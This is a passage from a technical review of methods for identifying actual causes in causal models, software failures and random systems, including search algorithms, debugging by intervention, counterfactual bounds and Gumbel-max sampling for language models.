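The investigator has to supply the score, and Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general recipe for one. The choice is easy in some systems, such as their simulated flock, where some agents collide with an obstacle. Agents farther from the obstacle's center are closer to avoiding the collision, so distance from the center makes a good score. For a car crash, an investigator could similarly use the gap between the car and the obstacle it originally hit. Other outcomes have no such measure. An AI agent either issues a refund or does not, and it is hard to say what would count as almost not issuing it.

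Scores that sound sensible can also make the search worse. Reyd and colleagues compared six scores on a model of a key theft, whose equations consist mostly of ANDs and ORs. Counting the variables equal to 1 worked best. Favoring interventions that disturbed the system as little as possible did worse than both controls, which gave interventions random scores or all the same score. Small changes usually make for better explanations, but an intervention that barely disturbs the system is unlikely to be close to preventing the outcome. An investigator with no good idea for a score may therefore do better with random or identical scores.

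### Searching backward from the outcome

Reyd and colleagues' second algorithm needs the causal graph. A cause can affect the outcome only through the outcome's parents, which are the variables in the outcome's equation, so the algorithm searches among those parents first. It then replaces each cause it finds with that cause's parents and searches again.

The bottle's parents are SH (Suzy's hit) and BH (Billy's hit). Of the three ways to change one or both of them, only setting SH to 0 while holding BH at 0 saves the bottle. Suzy's hit is therefore a cause, with Billy's miss as the witness. The algorithm then replaces SH with its only parent, ST (Suzy's throw), and keeps BH at 0. Setting ST to 0 also saves the bottle, so Suzy's throw is a cause too. ST has no parents in the model, so the search ends after four queries, compared with 33 for beam search with no limit on b.

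The algorithm needs fewer tests partly because it treats each group of parents as a complete set. It either changes each variable in the group or holds it fixed, and leaves none alone, so k yes-or-no parents give 2ᵏ options instead of 3ᵏ.

When the algorithm moves from a cause to its parents, it has to carry the witness along, as it did with Billy's miss. If a cause has several members, it has to trace back from every subset of them, since another cause may combine one member with a parent of another member. It also has to trace back from interventions that changed more than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, changing A and B together cancels the outcome, although a smaller change would be enough. Tracing back from the pair reveals the joint cause {G, H}, but tracing back from A or B separately does not.

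Reyd and colleagues prove that with these additions an exact version of the algorithm finds every actual cause. It also finds some sets that are too large, but removing every set that contains another, smaller set it found leaves only the actual causes.

The proof starts from an intervention that cancels the outcome and a region of the graph that contains the outcome but none of the variables the intervention forces. If we force every parent just outside the region to the value it takes under the intervention, everything inside behaves as it does under the intervention, so the outcome still disappears. We can start with a region that contains only the outcome and enlarge it layer by layer until the changed variables on its boundary are exactly the cause. In a model with n variables, including the outcome, this takes at most n − 1 steps.

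The guarantee holds only if the causal graph is correct and has no loops, each variable has a finite number of values, and the investigator tests every option within each group of parents. When the groups are large, the investigator can run beam search inside each one instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

### Results on the key-theft model

Reyd and colleagues compared the algorithms on a model that Amjad Ibrahim and Alexander Pretschner introduced in 2020. In the model, several attackers try to obtain a computer's master key. An attacker can decrypt the key after getting the encrypted version from a file or a database and the passphrase from a script or the network. An attacker can also steal the decrypted key from a key management service, which requires a debugger and access to the service. If several attackers could decrypt the key, only the first in line does, and the others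 are backups, like Billy. The same rule applies to stealing it.

In one case with three attackers, the second decrypts the key and the third would otherwise have done so. The actual causes are the following:

- someone decrypted the key
- attacker 2 decrypted the key
- attacker 2 had the passphrase
- attacker 2 had the encrypted key
- attacker 2 found the passphrase in the script and on the network (a joint cause)
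- attacker 2 found the encrypted key in the file and in the database (a joint cause)

All the causes except the first need a witness, which is that attacker 3 did not decrypt the key. The last two are joint causes because either source alone would have been enough. The list is complete, but it describes one attack at several levels of detail.

The researchers generated 20 cases for each number of attackers. The exact backward search found every cause in every model size they tried. In the table, the number of variables excludes the outcome, and the numbers of interventions and queries are approximate.

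| Attackers | Variables | Possible interventions | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 500 | 0.02 s |
| 5 | 57 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3,000 | 0.15 s |
| 10 | 112 | 3 × 10⁵³ | 60,000 | 1.23 s |

They then compared plain beam search with an approximate backward search that used beam search inside each group of parents. They scored each list of causes from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the correct list. (The score is twice the number of causes on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists.)

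With two attackers, plain beam search did as well as the backward search once b reached 16. With five attackers, the backward search scored 83 to 90 points higher on average at every value of b, so plain beam search averaged at most about 17. With ten attackers, the backward search's advantage grew from 22 points at b = 2 to 88 points at b = 256. The backward search also used at least 56% fewer queries in every setting.

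These differences are large, but the model suits the backward search unusually well. Each cause involves only one or two attackers, so the causes stay small as the number of attackers grows.

### Results on random models

To see how each part of the algorithms contributes, Reyd and colleagues generated 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, small enough for an exhaustive search to find the correct answers.

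| Search | Models solved exactly | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no limits | 100% | 1,342 |
| Beam search, b = 4 | 59% | 148 |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 68% | 374 |
| Beam search, b = 256 | 83% | 1,331 |
| Beam search, at most 2 rounds | 56% | 70 |
| Beam search, at most 3 rounds | 76% | 250 |
| Beam search, at most 5 rounds | 95% | 935 |
| Beam search, no limits, no pruning of supersets | 100% | 13,464 |
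| Backward search, no limits | 100% | 938 |

Pruning reduces the number of queries without losing any causes. When the researchers stopped pruning supersets, the median number of queries rose tenfold, although the number for a typical model only tripled. Expanding interventions that had already canceled the outcome raised the median further, to 16,256.

Limiting the number of rounds worked better than limiting the width of the beam. The search solved more models with three rounds than with a beam of 16, and used fewer queries. With five rounds, it solved more than with a beam of 256. This may be because the researchers had no useful score for random models, and so no good basis for choosing what to keep in the beam. A limit on rounds rules out only interventions on many variables at once, so it is probably the safer way to save queries when an investigator lacks a good score.

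When every cause in a model was a single variable, beam search needed fewer queries than the backward search, because it tests small interventions first, while the backward search also tests combinations that turn out not to matter. The backward search also performs poorly when variables have many parents, or when many paths through the graph split and rejoin. In models with 30 variables, most of which had four parents, a fast approximate version of the backward search scored no higher than 55 out of 100, while beam search reached 96. However, beam search needed about 64,000 queries, compared with at most 22,000 for the backward search.

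### Methods that use the equations

Both of these algorithms treat the system as a black box that answers queries. If an investigator has every equation, other methods become available.

Ibrahim and Pretschner's method finds one smallest cause by integer programming, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints and make some total as small as possible. It works only for yes-or-no variables, whose equations can be rewritten as linear constraints. For example, if x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then z = x ∧ y is equivalent to z ≤ x, z ≤ y and z ≥ x + y − 1. The method adds a constraint that the outcome does not occur, and a standard solver looks for the solution that changes the fewest variables.

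Reyd and colleagues compared this exact integer program with their own backward search on key-theft models with 2 to 15 attackers. The heavily simplified form of the search they used has no guarantee, but it also found a smallest cause every time. It was faster than the integer program when b was 4 or 32, but just as slow on the largest models when b was 256. Plain beam search stayed accurate on large models only with a beam of 256.

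An engineer may need only a smallest cause to prevent a failure, but dividing responsibility among several causes requires the full list. Woydt and colleagues produce that list with a structure they call a witness map.

Their method works backward from the outcome's absence, whereas the usual approach changes a variable and checks the outcome. It finds which values of the outcome's parents would prevent the outcome, then which values of their parents would produce those, and so on. This produces a table of every complete assignment of values in which the outcome does not occur. To test a candidate and a witness, the method searches the table for an entry that matches the actual context and the witness's actual values, without trying the candidate's alternative values one at a time. If there is a match, AC2 holds.

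The witness map determines which sets of variables to look up. It starts with the outcome alone and repeatedly replaces variables with their parents, keeping or dropping others. For the broken bottle, four pairs of variables pass the test, the same four that saved the bottle in the second round of beam search. The method then splits each pair into changed and held variables in every possible way and keeps the smallest changed sets, which are Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

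Woydt and colleagues prove that their method returns all the actual causes and nothing else. In the worst case, it needs on the order of 3ᵃ lookups, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome. In practice, for models with at least 10 variables, pruning let it skip an average of over 97% of the sets in the map when the graph was fairly dense and 73% to 94% when it was sparse.

The limit is memory, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the size of the table. All 390 test models, which had 3 to 15 variables, ran to completion on a computer with 32 GB of memory, but models with 16 variables did not fit.

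Woydt and colleagues describe their method as the first with such a guarantee and say that Reyd and colleagues offer none. But they cite a 2025 workshop version of Reyd and colleagues' work, and the revised version contains the proof described above. The exact backward search now offers the same guarantee without requiring the equations, and it has handled a model with more than 100 variables, though that model was a favorable one. Woydt and colleagues timed the backward search only on finding a single cause. A fair comparison would have both methods list every cause in the same models.

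### When each query is an experiment

Solving a set of equations takes almost no time. The 60,000 queries for ten attackers took just over a second. If each query required running a program for a minute, the same search would take about six weeks. Methods for debugging real software are therefore designed to get as much information as possible from each run.

The best-known early method is delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999 and developed further with Ralf Hildebrandt in 2002. It shrinks an input that makes a program fail by splitting it into pieces and testing whether one piece, or everything except one piece, still triggers the failure. If so, it continues with that smaller input; otherwise, it cuts the input into finer pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. If one line in a thousand triggers the failure by itself, about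 ten rounds of halving will isolate it. The result is close to a sufficient explanation, but not always a minimal one, because the failure might persist if two elements were removed together.

Group testing uses a similar idea to find culprits among many suspects. One test on a group shows whether it contains at least one culprit. If there are N suspects and D culprits, repeated halving finds each culprit in about log₂ N tests, or D log₂ N in total. With 64 suspects and one culprit, this takes 6 tests, while testing the suspects individually could take more than 60.

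### Adaptive interventional debugging

*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) combines group testing with information about the order of events. It covers programs that fail on some runs but not others with the same input, often because the timing of parallel threads varies.

In one of their cases, programs that used Npgsql, a library for connecting to PostgreSQL databases, sometimes crashed when opening a connection. Logs from 50 successful and 50 failed runs contained 14 events that occurred in every failed run and in no successful one. Only three were part of the causal chain. The others were side effects or happened to occur at the same time, and the logs were not enough to distinguish them from the causes.

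The method works in five steps.

1. **Find suspects in the logs.** Standard statistical debugging ranks events by how closely they track the failure. The method keeps only those that match it perfectly, as in the Npgsql case.
2. **Put the suspects in order.** If one suspect comes before another in every log that contains both, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Causes precede their effects, so the resulting graph includes every true causal link between suspects, along with many false ones.
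3. **Discard whole branches.** Where the graph splits, at most one branch can contain the causal chain. Suppress all the events in one branch, or in several branches at once, and run the program. If it still fails, discard them all.
4. **Halve what remains.** Suppress the earlier half of the remaining chain. If the failure stops, that half contains a cause, so divide it again. If the failure continues, discard that half.
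5. **Check the other suspects in the same run.** If a later suspect disappears and the program still fails, the failure does not depend on it. If a later suspect still occurs and the program succeeds, it is not part of the chain either, because the method assumes that every event in the chain leads on to the failure. Discard it in both cases.

Step 5 does not apply to suspects that came before the suppressed events. A true cause among them may still occur in an altered run without leading to the failure, because the intervention broke the chain after it.

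To suppress an event, the method makes the program behave as it does in successful runs. It can add a lock to keep two threads from using the same data at once, slow down a function that finishes too early, or replace an incorrect return value. Some of these changes would be unsafe. For example, a function that looks up an average salary can safely return a substitute value, but one that updates a salary can't simply report success, because other parts of the program may rely on the update. The method depends on developers to mark which functions leave the program's state unchanged, and it drops any suspect it can't suppress safely.

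The paper's worked example has 11 suspects, P1 to P11, and the true causal chain runs from P1 to P2 to P11 to the failure.

| Run | Suppressed events | Does it fail? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P4, P5, P6 | Yes | Discard this branch |
| 2 | A second branch | Yes | Discard P8 and P9, leaving six suspects |
| 3 | P1, P2, P3 | No | At least one is a cause |
| 4–5 | Smaller groups | No | P1 is the root cause |
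| 6 | P2 | No | P2 is a cause. P7 still occurs, so discard it |
| 7 | P3 | Yes | Discard P3, and P10, which disappeared with it |
| 8 | P11 | No | P11 is a cause |

Testing the suspects one by one would have taken 11 interventions instead of 8.

The advantage can be larger in bigger graphs. Suppose the graph has J places where it splits, each into at most T branches, and the longest path contains M suspects, D of which are causes. Discarding branches first takes at most

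J log₂ T + D log₂ M

interventions, while plain group testing may need

D log₂ T + D log₂ M.

The first total is smaller whenever the graph has fewer splits than there are causes to find. With 2 splits, 8 branches at each, 32 suspects on the longest path and 5 causes, the limits are 31 and 40. These figures do not include the savings from step 5.

### Results on real and synthetic programs

Fariha and colleagues tested their method on three open-source cases and three of Microsoft's internal systems. In every case, the explanation matched the developers' own account or the developers confirmed it. The internal systems had been failing intermittently for months, and nobody had found the exact causes.

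| Program | Suspects from logs | Events in the causal chain | Interventions | Group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka application | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB application | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Data-center network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test platform | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Health reporting module | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

The second-to-last column gives the number of interventions the method used, and the last column gives the most that group testing could have needed. Group testing might have needed fewer, so the two columns are not quite comparable.

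A test on synthetic programs gives a fairer comparison. The researchers generated 500 programs for each setting, with up to 284 suspects, and ran both methods on them. Both always found the correct chain. Group testing took up to 217 interventions, while the new method took at most 52. The new method also took fewer on average. Part of the improvement came from grouping suspects by time. Causes tend to lie close together in the sequence, so grouping by time leaves more groups without any cause, each of which the search can discard after one test.

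The method also shows how the failure developed. In the Azure case, a program cached entries that expired after one second, ran some tasks, and then tried to read an entry. Occasionally, a temporary fault triggered slow error-handling code, and the entry expired before the program read it. The method found a chain of seven events that matched this account. A developer who saw only the slow task among 64 suspects could easily have missed its connection to the cache.

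### What the method assumes

The method assumes that each failure has a single root cause, which always leads to the failure through the same sequence of events. Fariha and colleagues cite studies of real bugs in which one fairly simple condition usually captures the root cause. If a program fails in several different ways, developers can often group the failures by their error records and investigate each group separately. The logs must also record the root cause in some form; otherwise, the method can find only the nearest recorded event in the chain.

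Backup causes are a more serious problem. Suppose two errors always occur together and either one would crash the program. Suppressing both prevents the crash, so the search divides the pair. The program still crashes when only one is suppressed, so the search discards each in turn and finds no cause, although the two errors are a joint cause under the 2015 definition. The method also has no equivalent of a witness, so if Suzy's and Billy's throws were two threads of a program, it could not identify Suzy's as the cause.

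Reyd and colleagues' searches can handle both situations, but they may take thousands of queries. If a system is slow to run, an investigator may reasonably start with group interventions and turn to a search with witnesses only if the group results are inconsistent, for example when a pair matters together but neither member matters alone.

Anna Fariha and colleagues left multiple root causes and multiple causal paths for future work. Fariha and Alexandra Meliou later worked with Sainyam Galhotra and others on DataPrism (2022), which intervenes on data instead of program events. When a system performs badly on a dataset, DataPrism changes properties of the dataset to find which ones are responsible.

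The number of interventions also understates the computing involved. A program that fails only occasionally may succeed under an intervention by luck, so Fariha and colleagues run it several times for each one. A single failure rules out every event in the suppressed group as a cause, because the program failed without them. A series of successes is weaker evidence, since the program might have succeeded on those runs anyway.

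## Systems that give different answers to the same test

When a system uses randomness, the same intervention can prevent the outcome on one run and not on the next. Suppose an AI agent has paid a refund that it should have refused. A developer deletes one sentence from the customer's message and runs the agent ten times, and the agent pays the refund in four of those runs. It is then unclear whether the sentence caused the original refund.

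The developer could be asking how often the refund goes out without the sentence, with fresh random draws on each run. Ten runs give a rough estimate, and more runs improve it. Or the developer could be asking whether the refund would have gone out on the original occasion, with the same random draws and only the sentence missing. The definition of an actual cause concerns this second question, because the context includes the random draws.

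*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) calls the first kind of question forward-looking and the second retrospective. In its example, a patient took a drug and survived, and we want to know what would have happened without the drug. A clinical trial can estimate how many such patients survive untreated. But this patient's survival is also evidence about the patient, and a retrospective answer has to take it into account.

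### Why experiments cannot settle every case

*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty using a system with one input and one output, each 0 or 1. On every run, a hidden random draw selects one of four rules.

| Rule | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 |
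| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one system selects "copy" or "flip" with equal probability, and another selects "always 0" or "always 1" with equal probability. In both systems, each input produces a 0 half the time. An experimenter could choose the inputs and record the outputs for a million runs without learning which system produced them.

When a run has input 0 and output 0, we can ask how probable it is that input 1 would also have given 0 in that run. In the first system, the rule must have been "copy," so input 1 would have given 1 and the probability is 0. In the second system, the rule must have been "always 0," so the probability is 1, even though the two systems produce identical experimental data.

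The equations show what is missing. Experiments reveal two quantities:

P(output 0 given input 0) = p(copy) + p(always 0)

P(output 0 given input 1) = p(flip) + p(always 0)

The probabilities of the four rules add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns but only two equations. The answer to the single-case question is p(always 0) divided by the first quantity, and the equations do not determine p(always 0).

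More queries don't help, because each one draws a new rule and nobody can put both inputs through the same draw. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that a quantum version of the system would supply the third equation, but cars and software have no such version. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a 2025 overview, explains more generally that single-case questions require stronger assumptions than experiments do, because they involve both the world that occurred and a hypothetical one.

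### Reporting bounds

The most cautious response is to report every answer that fits the data. Let a be the rate at which the outcome occurs in the unchanged system, and b the rate after the intervention. Given that the outcome did occur, let q be the probability that it would still have occurred under the intervention. The two equations above imply

max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ q ≤ min(a, b) / a.

The upper limit holds because p(always 0) cannot exceed either rate. The lower limit holds because "copy," "flip" and "always 0" have a combined probability of a + b − p(always 0), which cannot exceed 1.

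| Rate in the unchanged system | Rate after the intervention | Probability that this occurrence would have persisted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| 90% | 20% | 11% to 22% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% to 50% |
| Any | 0% | 0% |

The bounds are narrow when the failure nearly always happens and wide when it is rare. Experiments do give a definite answer if the intervention always prevents the outcome or never does.

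The bounds take more work to compute in larger models. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) optimizes over the unknown noise distribution to find the smallest and largest answers that fit the data. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) points out that this approach is always available but can leave a range too wide to support a decision.

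Extra assumptions narrow the range. The best known is monotonicity, the assumption that an intervention that makes the outcome less common overall never causes it in a case where it would not otherwise have occurred. This rules out "flip," so q equals b/a, the upper limit. For the rare failure in the table, the answer becomes 50%.

Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity plausible but untestable, so an investigator has to justify it using knowledge of the system. The assumption seems reasonable when the test deletes a planted instruction to pay a refund. It is much less reasonable when the test adds a lock to a program with parallel threads, because the change in timing could prevent one crash and trigger another.

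### Recovering the noise from the record

Sometimes the record of the original case reveals what the random draws were. Judea Pearl's procedure for single-case questions then has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise from what happened.
2. **Action.** Make the intervention.
3. **Prediction.** Run the model forward with the inferred noise.

For example, if we observe X = 5 and Y = 3 in Halpern's equation X = U + Y, then U must be 2. If we had forced Y to be 10, X would have been 12.

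Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, use this procedure to find which part of a system caused a failure, and when. Each component's value at time t follows the equation

Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + f(previous values) + Nₜ,

where N is noise and f describes how the component responds to itself and its causes. They train a neural network to approximate f, then recover the noise by subtraction:

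Nₜ = Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁ − f(previous values).

Feeding this noise back into the model reproduces the failed run exactly. The researchers then replace the noise in one component at one moment with a normal amount, and a classifier judges whether the failure is gone. Because a fault can change how a component behaves as well as the noise that disturbs it, they also test a broader intervention that both replaces the noise and restores the component's normal equation at that moment. The broader intervention identified more root causes.

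The subtraction works only if the noise is additive and the learned f is accurate. Any error in f ends up in the recovered noise, which the investigator then carries into the hypothetical run. Adding a constant to f doesn't change the answer, because the recovered noise falls by the same amount. *CAFE* (2026) uses this fact to prove that data can determine single-case answers when noise is additive, provided that further conditions hold, such as that the causal graph can be determined from the data.

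Many systems do not allow exact recovery. In the system with four rules, seeing input 0 produce output 0 eliminates "flip" and "always 1" but leaves both "copy" and "always 0." Their probabilities depend on the original mix of rules, which the experiments could not determine.

### Reusing the random seed

A simulator seems to avoid the problem because its random number generator produces a fixed list of numbers from a starting value called a seed. An investigator who reuses the seed gets the same list.

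*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why using the same list of random numbers does not guarantee the same draws for the same events. It studies simulated epidemics in which a person becomes infected if a random number U between 0 and 1 falls below that person's risk. Suppose the risk is 30% without a vaccine and 12% with it. A person whose U is below 0.12 gets infected either way. Someone whose U is between 0.12 and 0.30 gets infected only without the vaccine, and anyone with a higher U avoids infection either way. A real trial cannot sort people into these groups, but a simulation can if each person keeps the same U in both runs.

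Suppose the vaccine is a placebo. The program still draws a number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works, and the answer is always no. Each extra draw uses up a number on the list, so every later event gets a different one. People recover at different times and infect different contacts, even though the vaccine did nothing.

Giving each type of event its own list of random numbers reduces the problem, but an extra event can still shift the draws for later events of the same type. Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each draw from the seed and a permanent name for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 6," so that extra draws elsewhere do not affect it. A placebo run is a partial check. If its results differ from the baseline, the draws are misaligned, but matching results do not prove that they are aligned. Some events will have no counterpart in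 the other run, such as the illnesses of a child who was born only because the vaccine saved a parent's life.

*lepidoptera* (2026) is a general simulation engine that gives each simulated individual a separate seed. It can recompute only the variables that an intervention affects, keeping the random draws for all the others fixed.

Even perfectly aligned draws give an answer about the program, which may not be the answer for the real system. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026), a simulation study of how people learn from one another, states that sharing random numbers "does not create identification" because the model itself defines the counterfactual. The vaccine example shows how much the answer can depend on a programmer's choice. Suppose the program infected vaccinated people when U was above 0.88 instead of below 0.12. Their risk would still be 12%, but everyone infected without the vaccine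 drew less than 0.30, so the vaccine would have protected all of them, compared with 60% under the original rule.

### Assuming a noise mechanism

The choice of mechanism matters even more when there are several possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four.

| Outcome | Original probability | Probability after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
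| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A common way to sample an outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and choose the outcome whose segment contains a random number. Suppose the original outcome was 2. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.50. After the intervention, that range belongs to outcome 3, so the answer is 3. If the programmer had put outcome 4 before outcome 3, the answer would be 4. No experiment can distinguish the two programs, because both produce every outcome at the right rate.

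The first answer is also strange because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before, yet it supposedly turned a 2 into a 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules out such switches. It allows the outcome to change from i to j only if the intervention raised the probability of j relative to that of i. With two possible outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity.

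A sampling method called Gumbel-max satisfies the condition. It draws a separate number Gᵢ for each outcome from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log pᵢ + Gᵢ.

To answer a single-case question, we keep the G values consistent with the original outcome and change only the probabilities. In the example, the outcome would still have been 2 with probability 1/1.3, or about 77%, and would otherwise have been 4. Three samplers that behave identically in experiments therefore give three different answers.

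Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same method applies to them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose output names blue as its favorite color and describes it as the color of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with new random noise, the output might thank the user for asking. If we reuse the original noise, the output describes purple as the color of lavender.

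Restarting from the original seed would not achieve this, because the altered prompt includes part of the original answer, so the random draws would be used at different positions in the answer. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at each token and regenerate the noise from it, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. However, many deployed models sample only from the most likely tokens, and the stability guarantee does not generally hold under that restriction.

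*Gumbel Machine* (2026) also replays recorded noise, to show how a piece of student writing might look if it had earned a different score. For text whose noise nobody recorded, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise values that could have produced it. The evidence is stronger when the noise was recorded. If a developer builds Gumbel-max into the sampler, replaying the noise shows what that program would have done, but for text from an unknown sampler, Gumbel-max is only an assumption.

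Other assumptions are also reasonable. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) train a mechanism from a broader family so that estimates of an intervention's effect vary less. This is useful in practice, but less variable estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth. An investigator who relies on any of these mechanisms should check whether the conclusion holds under another one.

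### Estimating how often the outcome occurs

An investigator can avoid assumptions about noise by asking only the forward-looking question. Reyd and colleagues do this when they extend their search for causes to random systems. They run each intervention several times with fresh randomness and estimate how often the outcome still occurs. If the rate is below a threshold, they count the intervention as cancelling the outcome.

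Running every intervention the same number of times is wasteful. If the outcome never occurs in 30 runs, the answer is already fairly clear, while a rate near the threshold needs many more. Reyd and colleagues therefore calculate a range of plausible rates after each batch of runs. If the outcome occurred in a fraction r of n runs, the ends of the range are the two values of q that satisfy

n × [r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))] = ln(2/δ),

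where δ is the accepted chance of error. With a threshold c and a small tolerance ε, the rule is:

- If the upper end is below c + ε, the intervention cancels the outcome.
- If the lower end is above c − ε, it does not.
- Otherwise, run it again, unless the budget has run out.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.30. If the outcome occurs in none of 30 runs, the upper end of the range is about 0.095, which is below the threshold, so the intervention cancels the outcome. If it occurs in 6 of 30, the range is about 0.065 to 0.41, which includes the threshold, so the investigator needs more runs. The method uses similar ranges to decide which interventions to keep and expand in the search.

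Reyd and colleagues tested this on their 300 small random models after adding noise, so that each variable had a fixed chance of taking a wrong value on every run. They counted a model as solved if the search returned exactly the causes in the noise-free version. The table gives results for a budget of 200 runs per intervention and a δ of 0.05.

| Chance of a wrong value | Solved, threshold 0.30 | Solved, threshold 0.15 | Wrong decisions, threshold 0.30 | Wrong decisions, threshold 0.15 |
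|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 79% | 64% | 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 71% | 38% | 5% | 24% |

At 10% noise, lowering the threshold cut the share of solved models from about 70% to 38%, probably because noise can bring the outcome back after an intervention that should have cancelled it. If this happens in 20% of runs, a threshold of 0.15 gives the wrong verdict no matter how precisely the investigator measures the rate. Tightening δ from 0.10 to 0.05 barely changed accuracy. Reyd and colleagues conclude that the threshold has to suit the system's noise level, which their algorithm cannot determine by itself.

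The threshold also has to suit how often the unchanged system produces the outcome. If a program crashes on only 10% of runs, an intervention that does nothing would pass a threshold of 0.30. An investigator should therefore measure this rate before choosing a threshold.

Adaptive sampling saved a larger share of runs when the budget was larger. With a budget of 200 runs per intervention, it needed 33% as many runs as fixed-size sampling at 2% noise, 62% at 5% and 85% at 10%. With a budget of 50, it needed 96%, 106% and 112% as many at the same noise levels. The savings also depended on the model, reaching 37% on the key-theft model with a budget of 50.

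### Averaging over witnesses

A random system also complicates the search for a witness, since holding a variable fixed may reveal a cause under some draws and not others. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace that search with an average, which they call probabilistic causal impact. Halpern's definition requires at least one witness that reveals the cause. Their measure reflects how often a randomly chosen witness does. To score a variable, they do the following:

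1. Draw the noise.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the variable, and a set of witnesses.
3. Run the model with the suspects and witnesses at their actual values.
4. Run it again with the same noise and witnesses, but with the suspects changed.
5. Record a 1 if the outcome occurs in the first run and not in the second, and a 0 otherwise.
6. Repeat, take the average, and multiply it by the chance that a random set of suspects includes the variable.

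The main example is a fictional bank that checks men's credit but rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because as a man she would have failed the credit check, and with good credit she would still have been rejected for being a woman. But Alice never actually failed a check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Changing her credit doesn't get her the loan, whichever facts we hold fixed, so her gender is the actual cause.

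In the random version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Among those it checks, it approves all men who pass, 5% of men who fail, 90% of women who pass and no women who fail. Changing only Alice's gender gives her a 4.5% chance of a loan (0.9 × 0.05), while changing only her credit gives her an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.9). Credit therefore looks four times as important as gender, even though the bank probably never checked her credit.

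To calculate the score for gender, we can sort the random draws by whether the bank would have checked Alice. The table shows her chance of a loan under each combination of suspects and witness (whether she failed a check).

| Would the bank check her? | Share of draws | Change gender | Change gender, hold witness | Change both | Change both, hold witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a woman or a man | 20% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
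| Only as a man | 70% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the overall average is about 59%. Two of the three possible sets of suspects include gender, which makes the score 0.59 × 2/3, or 0.394. The same calculation gives credit 0.298. Without the witness, the scores would be 0.315 for gender and 0.360 for credit, so the witness is what puts gender first. (Urbaniak and colleagues report 0.263 and 0.199 with the witness because their worked calculation applies the factor of 2/3 twice. The ranking is the same.)

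These scores average over everything that might have happened to an applicant like Alice. If the bank's records show that it did not check her, the first row no longer applies, and the scores become 0.44 and 0.29. All of credit's remaining score comes from runs that also change her gender. A positive score is therefore not enough to establish that a variable was an actual cause, although Urbaniak and colleagues prove that positive scores and actual causation coincide for certain choices of suspects, witnesses and alternative values.

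The method needs a causal model that can replay the same noise under different interventions, so the problem of the four rules applies here too. Several models may fit the data but disagree about individual cases. Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that remain plausible, which gives a usable number but does not show which model is right.

In return, the method can handle larger systems. In their benchmark, with a one-hour limit, listing every combination became infeasible at about 17 variables, while sampling remained feasible up to somewhere between 73 and 145. Sampling attributed the outcome correctly more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables. However, listing every combination is a weak baseline, and Reyd and colleagues' exact backward search has handled more than 100 variables in a favorable model.

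The main risk is that sampling will miss a rare witness. Suppose ten variables could serve as witnesses and only one combination of them reveals the cause. There are 1,024 combinations, so 500 random draws would miss the right one 61% of the time, and it would take about 3,070 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even if found, that combination would add at most about 0.001 to the score, which an investigator could easily mistake for zero.

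Sampling works much better when any combination that includes one particular variable will reveal the cause, because half of all draws then include that variable. Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmark has this structure, so they could search only small witness sets with little loss of accuracy. An investigator who does not know whether a system has this structure can make more draws and vary the size of the witness sets to see whether the ranking changes. A stable ranking is reassuring, but it does not rule out a witness that none of the draws included.

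## Re-running the real system from a restored state

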